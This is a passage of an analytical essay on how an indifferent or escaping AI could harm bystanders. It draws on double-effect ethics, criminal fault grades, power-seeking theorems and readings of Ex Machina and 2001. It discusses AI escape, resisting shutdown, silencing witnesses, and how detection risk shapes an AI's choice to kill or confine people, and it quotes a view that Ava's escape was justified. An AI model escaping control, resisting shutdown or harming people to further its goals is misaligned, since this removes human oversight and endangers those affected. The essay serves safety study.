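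Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, restated the doctrine in terms of how an agent involves the victim. Agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves someone in something to serve the agent's purpose, and that involvement contributes to harming them. Agency is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement, or when the involvement it intends does not contribute to the harm. Within direct agency, Quinn also separates harm that exploits a person's presence, which philosophers call opportunistic agency, from harm that removes a person who presents a difficulty, which they call eliminative agency. These correspond closely to harm as a means and harm by removing an obstacle.

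Quong uses that distinction to argue that you may kill an innocent person who threatens your life, because you are only eliminating a threat, but may not use a bystander as a tool for survival. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a person who is no threat and innocently blocks someone else's escape from a fire. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the person escaping may not harm the one in the way, and most people share that intuition. A cleaner standing in the machine's doorway is in much the same position.

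Quinn treats direct agency as worse because it presumes the victim is available for the agent's purposes. Someone who harms indirectly may presume only that the victim's harm matters less than the goal. Indifference is the extreme form of this second attitude, but an AI that gives people no weight will also treat them as available whenever they are useful.

### The man in the cave

The doctrine depends on being able to say which harms an agent intends, and this is harder than it looks. In Foot's example, a party of explorers has a fat companion who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him. They have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that his death would be a mere side effect: "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces." Foot thinks that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this argument, but would have great difficulty explaining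 where to draw the line. The obvious reply is that death is too close to being blown to pieces to count as a separate, unintended effect, so philosophers call this the problem of closeness. They have not agreed on how close an effect must be to count as intended.

Jonathan Bennett argued further that the pilot who bombs civilians strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. If they all came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have succeeded. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that the doctrine would condemn almost nothing if intention were understood this narrowly, since hardly any plan strictly requires someone to be dead. An AI that takes people apart for their atoms could offer the same excuse, because its plan requires only the matter they are made of.

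Quinn's version was meant to avoid the problem. Under it, the bombing is direct agency because the pilot intends the explosion to strike the civilians and the explosion kills them, whether or not the pilot intends their deaths. The two questions in the table avoid the problem in the same way. They concern what the person's presence contributes to the plan, so no one has to decide whether the AI intends the death or only the dismantling.

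Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem returns. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening, so he invents a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunken driver hits and kills him. Jack's agency counts as direct because he deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result. But Jack was not aiming at anything like a death. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very thing that helped Jack, and that Sam's absence helped him, not Sam's drive. The pilot can then make the same reply, because he was helped by the civilians seeming dead.

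In a simpler example from McMahan, a man sends his rich uncle out in the rain to close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The death is bad luck if the nephew only wanted the windows closed, but something much worse if he was hoping for the lightning so that he would inherit, although the causes and effects are identical. Quinn tried to limit such cases by applying the doctrine only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention. But asking an uncle to close some windows violates no right, so the doctrine then no longer condemns the nephew who hopes for lightning.

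The two questions about the plan can also mislead in a case like Jack's. Suppose the AI clears a corridor by sending the cleaner a false message, and the cleaner dies in a lift accident on the way to another floor. The plan would have worked if the cleaner had never been there and failed if the cleaner had stayed in the corridor, so the answers classify the case as obstacle removal. The cleaner was an obstacle, but the death was an accident. The answers show why the AI acted on someone, but an investigator still has to check whether that action led to the harm in a way the AI could have expected.

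### Objections to the doctrine

Foot once found the doctrine convincing but later gave it up. In her counterexample, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death is a side effect, because it is useless to the hospital, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between injuring people and failing to aid them matters most. Our duty not to injure is stricter than our duty to aid, and the hospital would injure one patient to aid five. On her view, the AI that encloses the sun violates the stricter duty, because freezing people injures them even if their deaths serve no purpose.

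Other critics, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible. A bad intention shows what was wrong with the agent's reasoning, but the act may still be allowed. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, argues that nobody has found a sound rationale for the doctrine, and rejects Quinn's claim that breaking it expresses a bad attitude toward the victim. Still others think that only the requirement of a good enough reason matters, and that the doctrine merely groups several unrelated exceptions to the rule against killing.

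Most of these objections are about whether side effects are easier to justify. An explanation of an AI's behaviour needs only the factual claim that some harms help a plan and others don't, which these objections don't dispute. An objection based on Joshua Knobe's experiments does challenge that claim. Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, you might say that a driver who diverts a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the worker's death, and that a driver who does it to save five people did not, although the death plays the same part in both plans. People who read about an AI harming a bystander will be inclined to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to ask whether the plan needed the harm before asking whether the AI "meant" it.

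### Four grades of fault

Criminal law sorts such cases largely by what the defendant knew. The *Model Penal Code* is a set of recommended statutes for American legislatures, and England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts 25 states whose rules on fault it has influenced. The Code has four grades of fault. From most to least blameworthy, and as they apply to causing a result such as a death, they are:

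- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

Someone who causes a death they foresee but do not want acts with knowledge if they are practically certain of it, and with recklessness if they only know of a serious risk and have no good enough reason to run it. Neither case can count as purpose. Foot's gravediggers act with purpose, while her merchants act with knowledge if they are practically certain somebody will die.

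The Code's definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, so a court could not convict the machine, but the Code's grades of culpability are still a useful scale. If the machine locks the cleaner in to prevent a phone call, knowing that nobody will come for a month, it confines the cleaner purposely and causes the death knowingly. If it estimates only a 5% chance that anyone is behind the door, it is at most reckless, and lawyers might dispute whether a 5% risk is substantial. If it never considered the possibility, it could be negligent if it should have. A machine that walks past a jammed door might be guilty of nothing, since under the Code an omission is a crime only if the law imposes a duty to act.

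The four grades do not measure the care weight. A killer who hates the victim and a killer who wants the inheritance both act with purpose, but only the first values the harm itself. An indifferent AI could fall under any of the four grades, depending on how the harm fits its plan and what it knows. Conscious disregard is also very hard to establish for a machine. It is easier to apply a looser sense of recklessness, in which the machine continues with an action despite signs that it may harm someone, because investigators can check which signs were available to the machine.

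### Inferring intention from choices

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness. Their basic idea is that if you do something to get a result, you would have no need to do it if the result were coming anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have lit the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

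More formally, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if there is some alternative a′ such that

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

where U is how good things are by the agent's own standards. Suppose the machine locks a door to keep a guard out, and the cleaner is inside. Keeping the guard out is worth 10 points to the machine and turning the lock costs 1, so locking scores 9. Leaving the door open scores 0. Now guarantee that the guard stays away whatever the machine does. Leaving the door open then scores 10, which is more than 9, so the machine intended to keep the guard out. If we guarantee instead that the cleaner is stuck inside, leaving the door open still scores 0. The cleaner's confinement was a side effect.

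The definition needs refining for agents that act for several reasons. Suppose keeping the guard out is worth only 5 points, and confining the cleaner is worth another 5 because it prevents a phone call. Locking the door still scores 9. If we guarantee either result alone, leaving the door open scores only 5, so the basic definition implies that the machine intended neither. Ward and colleagues therefore allow outcomes to be guaranteed together. With both guaranteed, leaving the door open scores 10, so the machine intended both. They also require the set of outcomes to be as small as possible, which excludes irrelevant results such as the cleaner missing dinner.

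An agent intends a result only in the circumstances where its choice makes a difference. If the lock had already jammed and the machine couldn't free it, the machine did not intend the cleaner's confinement, even if the confinement helped it. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues use an old example in which Louis, driving nervously to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death. Similarly, a machine that believes the room is empty can't intend to trap anyone in it.

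Since nobody can easily read an AI's beliefs and scores, Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour. The investigator arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the AI does, then checks whether the AI acts differently. Other researchers had trained a program on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put a coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not enough to explain what it did. Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4 by telling it that they might be having a heart attack and asking whether to chew some aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get them help.

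In another of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention and the definition gives the wrong answer. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The definition would then give the right answer, and GPT-4 may really have intended to teach the user. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the one fact it was supposed to change. The behavioural version provably matches the definition only if the AI makes the best choice under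 every such change and switches plans only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

Even if an AI met this requirement perfectly, the method would not reveal all of its motives. Suppose the test shows that the cleaner's confinement was a side effect. The machine may have been indifferent to it, or may have cared a little but judged that nine points were worth more. Varying the number of points the machine would lose by sparing the cleaner would tell the two apart. Suppose instead that the test shows the machine intended to confine the cleaner. It could be hostile, or it could have wanted only to prevent a phone call. To find out, the investigator could cut the phone line and make sure the machine knows it. A hostile machine would still lock the door, while one that wanted only to prevent the call would leave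 it open.

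## Why escaping puts bystanders at risk

An AI that does not care about a cleaner in its building could run there for years without hurting anyone, because its operators supply its electricity and computers and hardly any of its plans would involve the cleaner. If it escapes, it can affect many more people, and it has to get electricity and computers from somebody else. People will probably be looking for it, which gives it a reason to hurry and to keep witnesses quiet.

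None of this matters if the AI has no reason to leave. Many writers think almost any goal would supply one.

### The chess robot

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it gives a low score to any plan that lets this happen, and it resists. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes space, energy and matter because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. In getting these resources, Omohundro says, "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt". Barriers would not be enough to stop a capable system, because it would treat them as another problem to solve.

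Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath, but his argument doesn't depend on a defect of character. The robot's goal is about chess and includes nothing else. Omohundro also didn't think the result was inevitable. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), his paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" and describes them as present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom listed five things that would be useful for a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these things, because people file their tax returns without any drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Escaping could help an AI get most of the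 things on the list. Operators would find it harder to switch off or retrain an AI that had escaped, and the AI could reach more resources.

Bostrom also wrote that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI that treats people as threats has a reason to remove them as obstacles, and one that treats them as resources has a reason to harm them as a means to its goals.

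But the goals on this list are useful only under certain conditions. Survival is useful only if the agent's goal extends into the future. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort if the agent has no easy way to do it, and competitors may already hold whatever it could take. Bostrom's main example is a superintelligence with no rivals, which sends self-copying spacecraft across the universe with little effort. An AI that has just escaped containment is much closer to the cases where these conditions don't hold.

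### Counting the places a machine could go

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that collect rewards, which are numbers assigned to the situations an agent can be in. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose a machine has to settle permanently in one of four places: its own building, or a library, a warehouse or a power station outside. It earns 1, 2, 3 and 4 points a day in the four places, in some order, and there are 24 possible orders. The building earns it the most in 6 of them, so the optimal policy is to stay in those 6 and leave in the other 18. Leaving is optimal more often because three of the four places are outside, even though the machine places no value on freedom.

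The general version of the result applies when one choice leads to outcomes equivalent to all of the other's, and possibly to more. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the outcomes favour the first choice as favour the second. Being switched off is a single situation with no way out, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

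The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent always makes the best possible choice.
- The world has a finite number of situations, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
- In the version that covers being switched off, only the average reward over the very long run matters, so a slow or costly exit counts for nothing.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxed the first assumption by proving similar results for many other ways of making decisions. The last assumption is harder to accept for real AI, because developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

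The theorem also doesn't include bystanders. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in this sense take it away from others. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it tends not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. An AI might leave the cleaner unharmed for the same reason, since a living person could be useful later.

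### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

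Gallow then imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia, gives it random desires about every way the world could turn out, and asks which choices become more likely. In a single decision between two acts, neither act becomes more likely. With more acts or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

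The third bias fits the example of the four places, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only playing leads to further choices, so a Sia that makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play, other things being equal. The first bias may count against escape, because an escape that depends on how people react leaves a lot to chance.

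An act can also remain very unlikely despite a bias towards it. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Thorstad argues that even an AI that pursued power might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad also argues that the theorem gives little reason to expect an AI to try to disempower people. It suggests instead that an AI would resist being switched off, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying.

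Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts situations. Suppose designers replace the single "off" situation with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most rearrangements of the rewards now favour Dreamland. Either the danger has an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these situations are much the same, and counting them is little guide to what it would do.

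The four places have the same problem. If we divide the building into ten rooms and give each its own reward, there are thirteen places, and the best one is inside the building in 10 cases out of 13. The machine now usually stays, although we changed only how we described the building. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the theorem as a forecast, though not to the theorem itself.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by rearranging rewards. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to being one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

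*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea against Gallow and Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The paper counts an agent as more powerful if the agent can bring about a wider range of results. If one position allows everything that another does and more, no agent that maximises its expected score has a reason to prefer the narrower position, and some would take a risk to reach the wider one. Survival is usually the wider position, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing.

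Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An AI that leaves the building, for example, gives up the chance of getting help from its operators. The paper proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. An agent that is content with most outcomes might stay where it is safe to avoid the few terrible ones, while an agent that is content with only a few excellent outcomes might leave for a chance at them. The prediction is strongest for agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, because that would let them bring about almost anything.

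*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals by arguing that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If the incentive to escape is small, even a minor inconvenience may outweigh it.

Other critics question parts of the argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI has less reason to escape retraining, but it could still escape to get resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal,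 and that existing accounts don't support its conclusions about danger.

Most of these objections make it less certain that an AI would leave, or that it would keep gathering power afterwards. They give much less reason to think the cleaner would be safe from an AI that is already leaving. An AI might leave simply because its task is outside, and it could take a key card to get out without wanting power over anyone.

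### Six ways an escape can hurt people

The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What happens | Example | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI uses other people's property | It runs on a clinic's computer, which becomes too slow to show patients' records | Means |
| It overloads a shared system | Its data traffic makes a town's emergency phone line fail | Side effect |
| It silences a witness | It locks a technician out of the company's phones before he can report it | Obstacle removal |
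| It hurries | It reverses a van out of a car park without checking behind it | Usually a side effect |
| It abandons people who need it | It was running the lifts, and someone is now stuck between floors | Side effect or failure to rescue |
| It provokes a dangerous response | Engineers cut a district's power to stop it, and a patient's oxygen machine at home stops working | Usually a side effect |

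The AI could avoid some of this harm very easily. An idle computer might serve it just as well as a clinic's, and an AI that cared even slightly about bystanders would then choose the idle one, provided it could tell the difference. An indifferent AI takes whichever is easier to get. It also has no reason to prefer taking a penny from each of a million accounts to emptying one family's savings.

The phone line shows how a small change in the plan can change the kind of harm. If the line fails because of congestion, the failure doesn't help the AI and may even slow it down. But if the AI disconnects the line to free capacity for itself, the harm is obstacle removal, because the callers were using capacity it wanted.

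Haste is dangerous partly because checking for bystanders takes time. Bostrom notes that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. An indifferent AI therefore has no reason to spend even half a second checking whether a child is standing behind the van it is using to escape, unless hitting the child would delay the van.

An AI that cares a little may not look either. Suppose its care weight is 0.01 and it estimates a 5% chance that the van will kill someone. Looking could then save it at most 0.0005 points. If the delay lowers its chance of escaping by 0.001, looking isn't worth it. The same AI would look if it had plenty of time, so the time pressure of an escape can make an AI reckless without changing how much it cares.

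If the AI's departure stops a lift with someone inside, their being stuck is a side effect of the escape. If the lift had already broken down and only the AI knew, the AI has failed to rescue them. A manual release would help in both cases, as well as when the AI crashes or its operators switch it off, so operators can reduce this danger without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

The power cut is different because people choose it. The engineers may not know about the patient, and an indifferent AI would treat the blackout only as a threat to its plan. If the AI were counting on the medical emergency to keep the engineers busy, it would be using the patient's danger to help it escape.

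### When harm attracts attention

An indifferent AI may still have a good reason not to hurt anyone while escaping, because injuries attract attention. If a cleaner were killed, for example, the police would investigate and might find the AI.

In the earlier example, an AI with a care weight of zero chose plan B, which kills a bystander, over the harmless plan A because B was slightly more likely to succeed (0.901 against 0.900). If the death would start a search that cuts plan B's chance of success to 0.85, plan A's chance is higher by 0.05, so the AI chooses plan A and spares the bystander.

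The search protects the bystander as well as a care weight of 0.051 would without a search. The AI still does better with plan A if the death has more than about a 2% chance of starting the search. A hostile AI would choose plan B only if it valued the death itself at more than 0.05.

But the protection depends on the circumstances, as these variations show. The care weight is zero in all of them.

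| Situation | Success of plan A | Success of plan B | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would notice the death | 0.900 | 0.901 | B |
| The death would start a search | 0.900 | 0.850 | A |
| A search has already started | 0.849 | 0.850 | B |
| The bystander has seen the AI and will call security | 0.800 | 0.850 | B |

In the third row, an alarm has already lowered both plans' chances by 0.051, so the death doesn't reduce the AI's chances any further. In the fourth row, sparing the bystander leads to discovery. The AI might do even better with another plan, such as locking the bystander in a room without a phone, if that succeeded with probability 0.87. The risk of discovery would then deter the AI from killing the bystander but not from confining them.

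The protection is also weaker when harm would help the AI more. Suppose plan B would succeed with probability 0.950 without a search, and a search would still lower that probability by 0.051. The AI would then choose plan A only if the death had more than a 98% chance of starting a search.

Some harms attract little attention. The clinic might blame its slow computer on an ordinary fault, and nobody may learn that the AI knew about the broken lift. The risk of discovery therefore protects people better from violence than from theft or neglect. It also protects them only if the AI can predict how people will react, and an AI in a hurry may not take the time to do so.

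Bystanders lose this protection once discovery no longer matters to the AI. This could happen with a fairly weak AI that needs only ten minutes outside, if nobody can reach it in time, or with an AI that has become too powerful for anyone to stop. In both cases the search no longer hinders the AI, so plan B's chance of success returns to 0.901 and the AI picks B. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine turns against people at a similar point.

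*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds the prediction of power-seeking most reliable for AIs close to absolute power. Those AIs also have the least to fear from discovery, so the risk of being discovered protects people least from the AIs with the clearest reason to seek power. An AI that has only just escaped is much weaker. It has good reason to avoid causing a conspicuous death, but much less reason to go back and help someone it has left trapped in a lift.

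## Escaping machines in film and novels

At the end of Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a machine walks out of a building and leaves a man locked inside. Viewers disagree about whether she does this out of indifference or for another reason.

### What Ava does to Nathan and Caleb

In the film Ex Machina, Nathan runs the world's most popular search engine from a remote house, where he has built a robot called Ava. He keeps her behind glass and invites Caleb, a young programmer from his company, to spend a week judging whether she is conscious. Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory and build a better model, so he decides to help her escape. He changes the security system so that a power cut opens the doors instead of locking them. Ava then causes a power cut and walks out.

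Nathan, carrying a metal bar, meets Ava in a corridor and orders her back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes. He says yes, and she attacks him. Nathan breaks her arm, his android servant Kyoko stabs him in the back, and Ava kills him with the same knife.

Ava could not leave while Nathan was able to stop her, so his death is a case of obstacle removal. But she may also have hated him. Earlier in Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, she asks him, "Is it strange to have made something that hates you?" If she meant it, she had two reasons to kill him, and we can learn little from his death about what an indifferent machine would do.

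Caleb never tries to stop her. After the fight she finds him and asks, "Will you stay here?" He waits while she repairs herself with parts from older androids and covers her body with their skin. Then she leaves. He can't open the door and shouts her name, but she doesn't answer. She flies away in the helicopter that was coming to take him home. We never learn whether Caleb dies, but the house is isolated and the only other person there is dead.

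Ava used Caleb to get out, but he had already done everything she needed by the time the door locked, so his confinement was not a means to her escape. It was either a side effect or another case of obstacle removal, depending on what she thought he would do if he were free.

### Indifference

Ava may simply have had no further use for Caleb. She doesn't gloat, explain herself or stay to watch. Earlier in the film, he asks where she would go if she could go outside. She chooses a busy traffic intersection, where she could watch people, and adds that they could go together. In the last scene she is at an intersection without him, and nothing suggests that she misses him.

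Alex Garland filmed but left out a shot in *Ex Machina* that would have made it more tempting to conclude that Ava lacks empathy. As she talks to the helicopter pilot, the film would have switched to her point of view, in which his speech is only pulses of sound. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), Garland says he found the shot too leading and that it would have made Ava seem even more of a "cold robot". He also says, "I've never liked the interpretation that she has no empathy."

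That doesn't fully reject the indifference reading, because Garland goes on to suggest that Ava may feel empathy for Kyoko, and that a being can lack empathy for you without being incapable of it. In JoBlo's *Exclusive 1:1 Interview* (2015), he says he doesn't think Ava ever loved Caleb. An agent can have a different care weight for each person, so Ava's could be high for Kyoko and zero for Caleb. In SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending*, Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, asks whether Ava is selectively empathetic, as people are.

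There is little evidence in *Ex Machina* that Ava cares about other machines, though. She looks only briefly at Kyoko's body on her way out, and she uses the older androids for spare parts.

If Ava was indifferent to Caleb, *Ex Machina* illustrates the argument from indifference well. She wanted to escape, and opening his door would not have helped her do that.

### Distrust

Caleb was also the only living person who knew what Ava was. He worked for Nathan's company, and Nathan had just told him that her affection might be an act. If Caleb had realized that she had deceived him, he might well have told somebody what she was.

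Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava in *Ex Machina*, thought Ava was forming a real connection with Caleb until he gave a wrong answer, according to director Alex Garland's account in JoBlo. In their fifth session, Ava asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. Caleb says he doesn't know, and then, "It's not up to me." In Vikander's reading, Ava concludes that she can rely only on herself. Garland called this "a beautiful argument", although he took a harder view of Ava. Later that year he made a similar point to Awards Daily, saying that the other characters give Ava a reason not to trust them fully.

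The obvious objection is that Caleb then gave Ava as much reason to trust him as she could have expected from anyone. He stole a keycard, altered the locks and lied to his employer to help her.

If Ava left Caleb locked in because she distrusted him, she was removing an obstacle, which an indifferent AI would also have reason to do. But she might have cared about him and feared recapture more. Her behavior once she was safe is a better clue. An anonymous phone call from the city might have saved him, at some risk that the police would find Nathan's body and start looking for her. The film doesn't show her making one, though it ends too soon for us to be sure. If she never did, she valued Caleb's life less than avoiding that risk.

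### Resentment

Ava says she hates Nathan, and she might have hated Caleb too. He arrived as her examiner, with the power to fail her. In the fifth session she asks whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. When he says no, she comes the closest she ever does to accusing him, replying, "Then why do I?"

Some viewers find further evidence in Ava's smile. Just before leaving the house, she looks back over her shoulder and smiles, with nobody there to see it. *Ghosting In The Shell* (2021), an essay on the film, concludes that Garland believes Ava to be evil, and quotes him as saying that a smile like this is about as close as you come to your true self. But that remark leaves open what her true self is like. In a 2020 interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Ava's Smile*, Garland says that people may have seen an evil smile when "it was just a smile", which he had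 meant as evidence that she was conscious. Asked whether she is good or evil, he answers, "Ava's good, in my opinion."

Resentment is the least supported explanation for why Ava locks Caleb in. A hostile machine would give something up to hurt its victim, and Ava doesn't. She has a knife but doesn't use it on him, and she doesn't even tell him what she thinks of him. If she does lock him in out of resentment, the film doesn't support the argument from indifference.

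### A justified escape

Garland prefers to talk about whether Ava was right to escape. In Emblidge's *‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland Wants You To Stop Calling Him*, he calls the film "a prison break movie" about a machine in a glass box, her jailer and the jailer's friend. He told JoBlo that it is "legit" for Ava to use the friend to get out. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, he argues that sentient machines would have rights and that their creators shouldn't try to control them.

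Much in the film supports him. In Nathan's recordings, an earlier android repeatedly asks why he won't let her out. Caleb tells Ava that reprogramming her mind would be the same as killing her. He also plans to do to Nathan roughly what Ava later does to him: "When he wakes, he's locked inside, and we've walked out of here." If we accept Caleb's plan because Nathan is a jailer, we have to ask how much of Nathan's guilt Caleb shares.

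Garland's defence probably isn't enough to excuse Ava. It covers deceiving Caleb to get out, and perhaps killing Nathan in self-defence, but it doesn't obviously cover leaving Caleb behind a locked door after Nathan was dead. Thomson would not allow her to leave him there even if he were innocently blocking her way out of a fire, and he wasn't in the way at all. Ava could reply that he might have had her captured again, but then her defence depends on whether her distrust was reasonable.

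An escape can also be justified whatever the prisoner feels about the people left behind, so this defence leaves open whether Ava was indifferent. Garland does, however, attribute her behaviour to how she was treated. He compares her to a 15-year-old who stabs someone after a childhood among addicts, and says that she had no inclination towards badness, but that humans imprisoned her from the start. On that account, a robot whom Nathan had treated decently might not have left Caleb locked in. This offers developers only limited reassurance, because the argument from indifference applies equally to a machine that nobody has mistreated.

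No one in *Ex Machina* gets to ask Ava for her reasons, though she might have been able to give them. Garland told Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, that he imagined her as having no unconscious motives, so she could say why she was angry or scared if asked. *Ghosting In The Shell* argues that the film can't settle the question, because Ava and Caleb meet under conditions that reveal too little for either to understand the other. The audience has the same problem, because we see only one choice, and several motives would have produced it.

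### HAL and the hyperspace bypass

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, reports a fault that the crew can't find, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. It then kills one of them during a spacewalk, cuts off the life support of three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. HAL isn't escaping from anything, but the killings are clearly obstacle removal, since even the hibernating crew could have interfered once they woke up.

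Garland told Fridman that HAL is neither good nor evil, because it has a mission to complete and shows little sign of an emotional life. He called it "a version of the paperclip", meaning the imaginary AI that destroys everything to make paperclips. That may be too simple, because an AI that gave some weight to the crew's lives but much more to the mission might also say what HAL tells Bowman, that the mission is too important for him to be allowed to jeopardise it. HAL says that it is afraid when Bowman starts to disconnect it, and Garland points out that this could be real fear or just a sensible thing to say to someone you want to stop.

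In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer blames conflicting orders for the computer's attacks on the crew. HAL was built to report information accurately, but officials told it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and his colleague. If the crew died, HAL would have nobody left to deceive, so it had a reason to kill them even if it did not hate them.

Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) contains a much purer case of harm as a side effect, although it has no escaping machine. The Vogons, a species of alien bureaucrats, demolish the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. When people panic, the Vogon captain points out that the plans have been on display for fifty years at Alpha Centauri, more than four light years away. The Vogons don't need anyone to die, and they would have demolished the planet in the same way if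 every human had left the day before. They are bad-tempered rather than indifferent, but their temper has nothing to do with the route of the bypass.

That same morning, the local council has sent a bulldozer to knock down Arthur Dent's house for another bypass, and Arthur lies down in the mud in front of it. The man in charge tells him that the bulldozer would suffer no damage if it rolled straight over him, but it stays where it is. Arthur can hold up the work only because the people doing it would rather not kill him. Lying in the way would not stop the Vogons. An indifferent builder therefore has fewer obstacles to remove than a caring one, since people who can't physically stop the work don't count as obstacles.

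### What indifference does for a story

Writers normally have to give a villain a reason to kill someone, such as jealousy or revenge. If the killer is indifferent, the writer needs only a plan that will hurt someone. By the end of *Ex Machina*, we know that Ava wants to leave, that the house is full of locked doors, and that Nathan's keycard opens them. She needs no secret grudge against Caleb to leave him locked inside. Douglas Adams uses the same device for comedy in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where the Earth is destroyed to make way for a hyperspace bypass, a trivial reason for so large a loss.

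A character who causes a death through indifference can also remain sympathetic. Garland told Awards Daily that Ava is the film's hero, a view that would be much harder to defend if she had enjoyed trapping Caleb.

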